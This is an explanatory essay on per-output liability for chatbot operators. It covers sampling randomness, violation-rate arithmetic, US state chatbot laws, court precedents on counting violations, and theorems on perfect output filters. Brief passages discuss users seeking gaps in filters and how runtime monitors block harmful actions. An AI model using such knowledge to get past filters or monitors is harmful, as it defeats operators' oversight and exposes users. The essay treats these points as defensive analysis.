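# Per-Output Liability for Language Models and the Compliance Rates They Can Achieve

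## Why a rarely failing model still produces many violations

Under per-output liability, a chatbot's operator can face a separate penalty or damages for each reply that breaks a rule. The operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying language model. Some statutes already set penalties for each violation. Such penalties work well enough for a product whose maker can inspect every unit before sale, but they are awkward to apply to language models, because replies vary by chance and people request so many of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts current use at billions of queries a day.

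### How a model produces a reply

A language model builds an output (one reply to one user) one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, including the user's prompt, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

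Suppose a rule forbids a chatbot from presenting itself as a licensed doctor, and a user asks whether it is one. After the words "I am", the token "not" might have a probability of 99.99%, and "a" might have most of the rest. With the same model and the same prompt, nearly every user gets the lawful answer, but about one in ten thousand gets a reply that begins "I am a". Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so some of those replies will go on to claim a medical licence.

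Angell and colleagues tested this on a large scale, using 313 harmful requests from a public test set. They drew 10,000 replies to each request from each of five small open models and used an automated judge to mark the harmful ones. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random draws, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the steadiest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Errors by the judge may explain some of the rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless, though the Olmo figure suggests this judge is more accurate than that. The percentages do not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the requests were all harmful and the models are much smaller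 than those behind the big commercial chatbots. The experiment does show that one good reply to a prompt is weak evidence that the next 10,000 will all be good.

### Taking the chance out of sampling

The obvious remedy is to remove the randomness. Most sampling software has a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

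Even that does not make replies fully repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. That order affects rounding. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

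Engineers can fix this too, but the fix slows the software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives repeatable replies even above temperature zero by fixing the seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices). The average slowdown is about 34%. An operator that rents its model may not have this option. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting when they use Claude Fable 5.2, and Real Python, a programming site, notes that the company's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

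Even if an operator achieves perfect repeatability, so that each prompt always gets the same reply, lawful or unlawful, the chance of a violation still depends on what people type. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this point from older research on safety-critical software. A frozen, deterministic program fails on the same inputs every time, but its assessors don't know all of those inputs or which ones will arrive next, so they have to treat failure as a matter of probability.

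Lowering the temperature does not reliably make replies more lawful. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Google model failed on about 7.6% of draws at temperature 1 and still failed on about 5.5% at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different types of response across these combinations, varying between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. At temperature 0 the share was still 5% to 12%, partly because the automated grader was inconsistent. The models fully complied least often at the highest temperature, which Larsen suggests may be because their text was less coherent. Lowering the temperature mostly makes replies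 more consistent, and if a reply is consistently unlawful, every user who types the same words receives it.

### The violation rate

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, write an output as a function of two things, the prompt *u* and the seed *r*. That is a handy way to see where a violation rate comes from. Let π(*u*) be the share of a service's traffic that consists of prompt *u*. Let *q*(*u*) be the probability, over all seeds, that the reply to *u* breaks the rule; Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. The violation rate *p* is the average of the second, weighted by the first:

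*p* = Σ π(*u*) × *q*(*u*), summed over all prompts.

When the random choices are fixed, each prompt *u* always gets the same reply, so *q*(*u*) is either 0 or 1, and *p* is the share of traffic that gets an unlawful reply.

A violation rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompts it receives. If one prompt in 10,000 touches on medical credentials, and the model breaks the doctor rule on one in 100 of those, then *p* is one in a million. On a health-advice site where one prompt in 100 touches on credentials, the same model's *p* would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Zhao reports a measured gap of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If a service received nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, the model would get about 13% of them wrong. With the mix reversed, it would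 get about 41% wrong.

Small differences in wording also affect how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate as small as the first is surely rough, but the gap is about eight orders of magnitude. A figure for *p* therefore means very little without a description of the prompts, including how people phrase them.

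### The arithmetic of a large service

The example service is an invented chatbot that sends 10 million replies a day, one in a million of which breaks a rule. By industry standards, the service is modest and its model is good. Engineers often count reliability in nines, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, contrast 99.9% with 99.999%. At 10 million replies a day, those levels mean 10,000 and 100 failures. The example service has six nines, or 99.9999%, which still means about 10 violations a day.

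For *N* replies, the expected number of violations is *N* × *p*, which comes to 10 a day and 3,650 a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same product to turn test results into expected incidents, and describes it as a first-order approximation that assumes independent events. The average doesn't need that assumption, because expected counts add up whether or not one violation makes another more likely. The yearly figure is therefore correct as long as *p* is right for the traffic.

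Independence matters for the next figure, the chance of at least one violation. Each reply is lawful with probability 1 − *p*. If replies are independent, all *N* of them are lawful with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ᴺ is very close to e⁻ᴺᵖ. For one day of the example service, that is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, so the chance of at least one violation is above 99.99%. The operator can expect a day without violations about once in sixty years. The daily count varies, but it falls between 4 and 17 on about 39 days in 40.

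What would a clean year take? *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of no failure over the next *n* tasks, drawn independently from a stated pattern of use. For a year of the example service, *n* is 3.65 billion. An operator that wants a 95% chance of getting through the year without a violation needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95, and hence

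*p* = −ln(0.95) / 3,650,000,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

That is 1.4 violations per 100 billion replies, some 71,000 times below the rate the service has now.

| Violation rate | Expected violations a year | Chance of a clean day | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3,650 | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 36.5 | 90% | effectively zero |
| 1 in a billion | 3.65 | 99% | 2.6% |
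| 1 in 10 billion | 0.37 | 99.9% | 69% |
| 1.4 in 100 billion | 0.05 | 99.99% | 95% |

An operator at the rate in the last row would expect one violation in about twenty years, but would have great trouble proving that it had reached that rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too low to estimate by plain repeated sampling, and the clean-year rate is lower still. Jones and colleagues put the usual size of a safety test at hundreds to thousands of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts from the example service's own traffic would have about one chance in a thousand of finding even one violation. The operator could therefore test in good faith, find nothing, and still have ten violations within a day of launch. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts more generally that behaviour nobody saw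 during development will become prominent in deployment through scale alone.

### When violations come in clusters

Real violations are unlikely to be independent. Kim and colleagues studied school-level arithmetic problems whose names and numbers they could vary. In three examples, each with a different model, a single value of one variable accounted for 81% to 86% of the errors. One model repeatedly failed when the fraction in a juggling problem was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem removed the scattered errors but not the repeated ones. Breaking a legal rule is a different kind of failure from an arithmetic error, but the rewording results from Angell and colleagues suggest that harmful replies cluster too. Jones and colleagues also find that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

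Concentrating the risk in a few prompts does not by itself change the overall chance of at least one failure. For a fixed list of prompts with different elicitation probabilities *q*ᵢ, Jones and colleagues give that chance as 1 − ∏(1 − *q*ᵢ). If each prompt arrives independently from the same population, averaging over the possible lists gives exactly 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ again. The clean-day and clean-year figures change when risky prompts arrive together, or when something goes wrong for many users at once. For example, a news story may send thousands of people to the same question, or a trick for getting round the safeguards may spread on a forum. Zhao points to further links between replies, such as shared users, stored documents and server routes.

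Suppose the example service's violations come in independent bursts of 100. The service still averages 10 violations a day, or 3,650 a year, but a burst occurs only about once every ten days, so about 90% of days are clean. The chance of a clean year is still below one in a thousand trillion. With bursts of 1,000, there are between three and four bursts a year on average, and the chance of a clean year is 2.6%. For a 95% chance of a clean year at the present violation rate, the violations would have to come in bursts of about 71,000, nearly twenty years apart on average.

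The maximum failure rate that allows a clean year rises in proportion to the size of the bursts, and for bursts of 1,000 it is 1.4 in 100 million. Clustering does not change the expected number of violations at a given failure rate. If each violation carries the same penalty, an operator with clustered failures owes the same amount on average as one with scattered failures, but owes it in lumps separated by long quiet periods that are easy to mistake for compliance. Clustering also weakens test evidence because, as Zhao warns, 2,000 related replies can carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

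### Two ways to write the rule

An operator breaches a zero-tolerance rule with a single violation, but breaches a rate-based standard only when its violation rate exceeds a stated limit. The example service breaches a zero-tolerance rule practically every day if its violations are independent, and practically every year even if they come a hundred at a time. It complies with a limit of one in 100,000 by a tenfold margin, although users still receive 3,650 unlawful replies a year.

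For any rule that turns on what an output means or does, Amer and colleagues favour the second form, a tolerated rate of violations. They want that rate to come with a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary because, as π(*u*) shows, it has no fixed meaning without them. They call this a normative recommendation, since their theorems show that errors will occur under some kinds of rule, but the people who write the rule must decide which errors to accept. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to forbid every violation or tolerate a stated rate of them, and what regulators and operators would have to measure in either case.

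## What the law counts as one violation

Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that it is a licensed doctor in five replies, spread over three conversations on two days. If the law counts outputs, the operator has committed five violations. It has committed three if the law counts conversations, two if it counts days, and one if it counts affected people. If the law only requires reasonable measures to prevent such claims, the operator may have committed none.

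A statute with a penalty for each violation has to define what puts an operator in breach (the trigger) and what a court counts when it multiplies the penalty (the unit). Recent American chatbot laws define the trigger in much more detail than the unit. For a large service, the choice of unit can change the total penalty by a factor of thousands.

### Liability for the reply, the harm or the system

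Under per-output liability, the unlawful reply is itself the breach. Whoever sues need not prove that the operator was careless or, under some statutes, that the reply hurt anyone. Negligence requires proof that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. Product liability does not always require proof of carelessness, but the claimant must still show that a defect in the product caused an injury. Damages under both mainly compensate for harm, so an unlawful reply that the user ignores normally costs the operator nothing.

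A duty to run a safe system requires the operator to have safeguards in place, such as a crisis protocol or an age check. A bad reply from the operator's chatbot is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach of that duty.

Plaintiffs often plead several of these together. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer-protection statute, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Unlike compensation for negligence, which grows with the harm, those penalties grow with the number of violations a court finds.

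### California's notices, protocols and reasonable measures

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to also cover some general-purpose chatbots. Under SB 243, a person who suffers "injury in fact" (real harm to them, beyond the violation itself) can recover $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if those are higher.

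The duties apply to the operator's practices rather than to each output, so the law does not impose per-output liability, though it appears to. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users it knows to be minors, it must also provide reminders to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An operator that does all this has complied, even if one reply in a million still encourages self-harm. A plaintiff could use such replies as evidence that the operator does not follow its protocol, but a single reply would be weak evidence.

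Even with these duties, the statute does not define what counts as one violation. The break reminder is due at least every three hours. If a teenager chats for ten hours and no reminder appears, the operator could be liable for three missed reminders, with damages of $3,000, or for a single failure to provide the feature, with damages of $1,000.

In September 2026, California replaced the provisions on minors with SB 1119. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 "per affected child for each negligent violation" and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but only for actual damages, with no fixed minimum. For emotional harm, the child must show serious emotional distress.

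The act lists 14 kinds of behaviour toward children that operators must guard against, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious and using excessive praise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June version, described a duty to implement "measures that prevent" the listed behaviour. The final act requires "reasonable measures to prevent" it. Read strictly, the earlier wording would make any forbidden reply proof that the measures had failed, whereas under the final wording a forbidden reply is only a reason to ask whether the measures were good enough. The final act kept the maximum penalties but dropped the punitive damages that the June version allowed. California had already moved in this direction in 2025, when the governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill.

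The penalty is multiplied by the number of affected children and the number of violations, but the act defines neither "affected" nor "violation". This matters most when an entire safeguard is missing. For example, SB 1119 requires a default limit of one hour on a child's continuous session. If an operator with 100,000 child users negligently omits that limit, a prosecutor could argue that all 100,000 are affected, for a maximum penalty of $500 million. The operator could answer that only children who stayed beyond an hour were affected. Breaching a duty to run a safe system can therefore cost an operator far more than a penalty on outputs, because every user is exposed to a gap in the system.

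According to Eichen and Leong, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July 2027. The act deletes SB 243's provisions on minors without a matching delay, so on its face it leaves California with neither those provisions nor most of the new duties in force for the first half of 2027.

### New York's unsafe features

New York's law comes closer to punishing outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) confirms that the version she signed was *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026). The law bars operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to minors, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Operators must also check age by an approved method before they provide such features to adults.

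The act defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that does one of twelve things "at any point during a covered AI companion-user interaction". Most of the twelve concern outputs, such as generating replies that suggest the chatbot is human, flatter the user or promote self-harm. The act contains no general defence for an operator that took reasonable measures.

The words "at any point" suggest that one stray reply is enough to prove that such a feature exists. An operator could argue that a feature is something engineers choose or could remove, and that a one-in-a-million accident of sampling is not a feature. If a court accepted this argument, operators would be liable for unsafe designs, and outputs would serve as evidence of them. If the court rejected it, the law would come close to zero tolerance.

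The act doesn't define "violation" either, and there are several plausible ways to count. A court could treat each unsafe feature as one violation, however many minors encountered it. The act makes it unlawful to provide the features "to a covered user", in the singular, which supports counting users instead. A prosecutor could also argue for counting interactions, or even replies, because a feature becomes unsafe through what it does during an interaction.

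The law is also vague in places about what triggers a violation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, it is unclear whether a chatbot that calls a 14-year-old's question excellent has engaged in flattery. If it has, many chatbots would have violation rates far above one in a million, and the number of violations would depend more on how a court defines flattery than on the quality of the model.

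### Idaho's cap and Texas's daily penalties

The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), in force from July 2027, sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. If actual damages are higher, the operator owes those instead, even if they exceed the cap. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties. A company that trained the model is not liable when another company operates the chatbot.

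The penalty section does not define a violation, but the $500,000 cap makes that omission much less dangerous. The section also does not say what period the cap covers. An operator would argue that it covers everything the operator ever does under the act, while the attorney general might prefer to apply it separately to each lawsuit.

Texas ties liability to intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids, among other things, deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. A rare reply that the operator tried to prevent would not meet that test. The attorney general must give the operator 60 days to cure a violation before penalties apply. They run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it does not. A continuing violation carries a penalty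 of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A daily penalty suits a fault in a system better than scattered replies, because the fault has a beginning and an end.

| Law | What puts an operator in breach | What multiplies the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A missing notice, protocol or reasonable measure | Violations, for each injured person who sues | $1,000, or actual damages if higher |
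| California SB 1119 | A missing assessment, protocol, default setting or reasonable measure, among other duties | Affected children and violations | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| New York S9051-B | Providing a feature that does any of twelve listed things | Violations, undefined | Up to $25,000 |
| Idaho | Breach of the act | Violations, undefined in the penalty section | $1,000, up to $500,000 per operator |
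| Texas | Mainly intentional misuse of AI | Violations, or days if the violation continues | $10,000 to $200,000, or $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

### How courts have counted repeated violations

When a legislature doesn't specify what counts as one violation, courts have to decide. Older cases about fingerprints, telephone calls and advertising show how much can depend on that decision.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints or similar data without proper consent. They can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The hamburger chain White Castle had employees scan a finger to access their pay slips and work computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that each scan creates a new claim. White Castle estimated that damages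 for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each.

The majority thought the statute's wording allowed no other reading. But it described damages as discretionary, so that a trial judge could award less, and it invited the legislature to reconsider. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that repeated collection of the same person's data by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. For 9,500 people at $1,000 each, that comes to $9.5 million. The amendment reduced the possible total by more than 99.9% without changing the forbidden conduct or the damages per violation.

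Finger scans and chatbot replies are both inexpensive, automatic events that people set off many times a day without thinking of them as separate dealings with a company. But White Castle's scans all had the same legal fault, because the company had never obtained valid consent, and it could have cured all of them with one form. A language model's failures are scattered and can't be cured that way.

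The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act sets damages of $500 for each unlawful call. A jury found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls with a recorded voice, which brought the total to $925,220,000. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not object to the $500 or to counting by calls. But it held that a total can violate the constitutional guarantee of due process even when the amount for each violation is lawful, and it sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this total did.

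The constitutional test for damages comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), in which the Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 for overcharging passengers by 66 cents. Damages fail the test only if they are wholly disproportionate to the offence and obviously unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit expected damages to fail only in extreme cases. An operator therefore can't rely on the Constitution to keep the total moderate, and can't easily predict where the limit lies.

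Penalties that a state collects are also subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California had sued over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. State law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and requires judges to weigh factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations, mostly copies of misleading documents and conversations with doctors, and imposed $1,250 for each, about $344 million in total.

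The appeals court struck out about $42 million of this because that part rested on conversations between sales staff and doctors, and the state had no evidence of what the staff had said in each one. The court upheld the remaining $302 million against the excessive-fines objection, partly because the company, with a net worth of about $70 billion, could easily pay.

In that decision, the court accepted a count based on communications, which is the closest these cases come to counting outputs, and required evidence of what those communications contained. With identical brochures, one copy is enough to prove the content of thousands. Because chatbot replies differ, a state seeking 3,650 penalties would need to find 3,650 unlawful replies among 3.65 billion, or persuade a court to accept an estimate from a sample.

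### The eight state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated, but each filed in its own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees this as a way to put the cases before local juries. The states are seeking civil penalties, deletion of data and court orders that could halt tests of advanced AI until safeguards are in place.

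The suits' main theory is that OpenAI deceived consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe. On that theory, the breach is the marketing, and the harmful replies in the chat logs help show that it was untrue. A court that followed the Johnson & Johnson case might count each advertisement as a violation, or perhaps each consumer who saw one. The number of harmful replies would then affect the penalty only indirectly, as a sign of how serious the deception was.

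Some of the claims concern the outputs more directly. Arizona, in Zweifel-Keegan's summary, treats it as unfair to offer a product that gives unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. That could support counting violations by product, by user or by piece of advice. Arkansas adds claims of negligence and defective design, which depend on harm, and claims under its children's online privacy law. Iowa highlights harm to older residents to obtain higher penalties. Since each case depends on a different state's statutes, the same conduct could produce eight different totals of violations.

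*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as responding, in part, that "no system can be perfect". That is a reasonable answer to a charge that particular replies were harmful, but a weaker one to a charge of deceptive marketing, because a company can describe an imperfect system accurately. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a separate suit in November, over cybersecurity incidents.

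### What the example service would owe

The example service sends 3,650 unlawful replies a year. To calculate the penalties, assume for now that every user is a minor in the state concerned, that every unlawful reply breaks that state's law, that the attorney general finds them all, and that the court imposes the maximum. Assume also that each conversation with unlawful replies contains five of them, because a chatbot that has claimed to be a doctor tends to repeat the claim, and that each of these conversations is with a different user. That makes 730 conversations with 730 users. At an average of two such conversations a day, about 316 days of the year would have at least one. Finally, suppose the service has 100,000 users in all.

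| Unit | Violations in a year | Idaho, with its cap | New York, at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful reply | 3,650 | $500,000 | $91.25 million |
| Conversation, or user who received an unlawful reply | 730 | $500,000 | $18.25 million |
| Day with an unlawful reply | 316 | $316,000 | $7.9 million |
| Unsafe feature | 1 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| User with access to the unsafe feature | 100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 billion |

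In New York, the highest figure, $2.5 billion, is 100,000 times the lowest, $25,000, for the same chatbot and the same replies. A court would probably reject both extremes. It could find $25,000 too little for a year of harmful messages to children, and it might well strike down $2.5 billion as an excessive fine because 99,270 of the users never received an unlawful reply. That still leaves a range from $7.9 million to $91 million, and the statute gives little guidance on choosing a figure within it.

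If Idaho counts each noncompliant reply as one violation, the service reaches the cap after 500 violations, which takes 50 days. Further violations add nothing to the penalty, though actual damages could still exceed it.

In California, an operator with the required notices, protocols and reasonable measures would owe nothing for these replies under SB 1119 or SB 243. If a court found the measures negligently inadequate, SB 1119 would allow $3.65 million if each of the 730 children counted once, or $18.25 million if each reply counted as a separate violation. Under SB 243, damages depend on how many injured people sue. If one in ten of the 730 users were injured and sued, and each proved one violation, the minimum would be $73,000. Texas would also collect nothing without proof of intent. With that proof, a violation that continued all year would cost the operator between $730,000 and $14.6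 million at the daily rates.

Under any law that counts violations by output, the expected penalty per reply is the violation rate, *p*, multiplied by the penalty per violation, *F*. If *p* is one in a million and *F* is New York's maximum of $25,000, the expected penalty is 2.5 cents per reply. If *F* is $1,000, it is 0.1 cents.

These penalty estimates are much too high for most services because they assume that all users live in one state. If the example service's users were spread across the United States in proportion to population, roughly 420 of the yearly violations would occur in California, 210 in New York and 21 in Idaho. New York's maximum, counting each violating reply separately, would fall to about $5.3 million. Idaho's penalty would be about $21,000 a year and would take more than two decades to reach the cap. Counting only violations involving minors would further reduce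 the New York and SB 1119 figures, by an amount that depends on how many users are children and what they ask.

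## Whether a model can be made never to break a rule

An operator whose chatbot never broke a rule would owe none of these penalties. OpenAI told the eight states that "no system can be perfect". Whether a chatbot can always obey a rule depends on the rule and on how much the chatbot still has to do while obeying it.

### A filter that makes no mistakes

Operators usually pass a model's outputs through a filter, which may be a list of banned phrases or a second model that checks each reply. Amer and colleagues worked out when such a filter can be perfect, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. A filter can trivially meet either condition alone by blocking everything or passing everything.

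The theorem concerns a model that can emit any finite string of characters. For such a model, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine in finite time whether the rule forbids any given string.

If an algorithm can decide the rule, the filter can run it. Conversely, suppose we have a perfect filter and want to know whether the rule forbids a string *w*. The filter takes both a prompt and a reply as input, so we can try every combination of prompt and seed in turn until the model produces *w*. This search always ends, because the model can emit every string. We then run the filter on *w* and the prompt that produced it. Because the filter never errs, its output is the correct answer. The search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides the rule, so if no algorithm can decide the rule, there can be no perfect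 filter.

The same construction shows that any filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a finite list of corrections would fix them all, and the corrected filter would decide the rule. A filter that blocks every forbidden output can err only by blocking permitted ones, so it must block infinitely many permitted outputs. Randomness doesn't help, because for any filter that makes random choices, there is some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

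### Rules about form, truth and effect

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a simple program can read the reply once, character by character, and report whether any of the phrases occurs. The program can also take a little context into account, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word follows it.

A rule against falsehoods can be decidable or undecidable, depending on what the falsehoods are about. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can separate all the true statements about whole numbers from the false ones if the statements may use both addition and multiplication. Such an algorithm does exist if the statements use only addition.

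The halting problem limits how well a filter can enforce rules about effects. Suppose a rule forbids a chatbot to write programs that delete the user's files. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first silently and then deletes the files. The second program is harmful if and only if the first eventually stops. A filter that always distinguished harmful programs from harmless ones could therefore determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

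The filter's task is hard because it must predict what the program will do. A monitor that watches the program run can instead block the command to delete files when the program issues it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes, provided that someone has listed the harmful actions and that the monitor detects every action in time to stop it. An operator could therefore use a monitor to ensure that its chatbot never makes a payment, but not that it never talks a user into making one, because the monitor can't intercept the user's decision.

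For text that people read, the proof covers only an idealised reader who exactly carries out any program encoded in a message, with unlimited time and memory. No human can do this, and Amer and colleagues say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". The proof therefore doesn't show that a rule against encouraging self-harm is undecidable.

### What the theorem leaves open

Real chatbots stop at a maximum length, so they can't emit every string, and strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them. Because their possible outputs are finite in number, a perfect filter exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each output. The table is of little practical use, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens, and for an undecidable rule no general method can produce a correct table for every length limit.

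The theorem also doesn't account for how often each string comes up, and an infinite set of strings can be very rare. If the first prompt in an endless list makes up half of a service's traffic, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, then the infinitely many prompts after the thirtieth together account for less than one request in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to reconcile two results. For some sets of correct answers, every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but the total probability of those errors can be made arbitrarily small with enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

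Amer and colleagues make the corresponding point about filters. For any rule and any fixed pattern of outputs, some finite list covers all but one output in a billion. A filter that passes only the permitted entries on that list lets no violation through and blocks a permitted reply less than once in a billion outputs. Building it is difficult because it requires the right verdict for every entry. But because such a filter exists, the theorem sets no minimum average error rate, and an operator can't cite it to explain why its rate is one in a million rather than one in a billion.

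An average violation rate over ordinary traffic is less reassuring when some users are looking for gaps in the filter. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt to obtain a forbidden reply, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, those attempts alone produce one violation per million requests. That equals the example service's entire violation rate, however well the filter handles other requests.

### False statements and the option to abstain

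Other research concerns false statements, which matter here because Arizona's suit against OpenAI treats inaccurate professional advice as unlawful. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often some models hallucinate.

The bound applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if it produces each piece of information about as often as it occurs in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

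Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Turing says that the chance of the next item being new is close to the share of items seen exactly once, so about 20% of future mentions will be of birthdays missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to produce unfamiliar birthdays about that often, but the training data doesn't show which date is right, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. Nearly all of these birthdays will therefore be false, even if the training data contains no errors.

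Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they show that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration. With *s* at 20%, *E* at 364 and *N* at a billion, each of the two middle terms comes to about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0) would then give a false date at least 19% of the time.

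Kalai and Vempala warn against reading this as a proof that falsehoods are unavoidable. The last term leaves room for avoiding them, because developers train a base model to predict text and then train it further to be useful, and the further training can make it less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a system that never errs because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for the same reason, but concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable.

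Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that if a model makes statements absent from its training data, some of them will, with high probability, be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem. Their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for sums, which a model can work out without having seen them.

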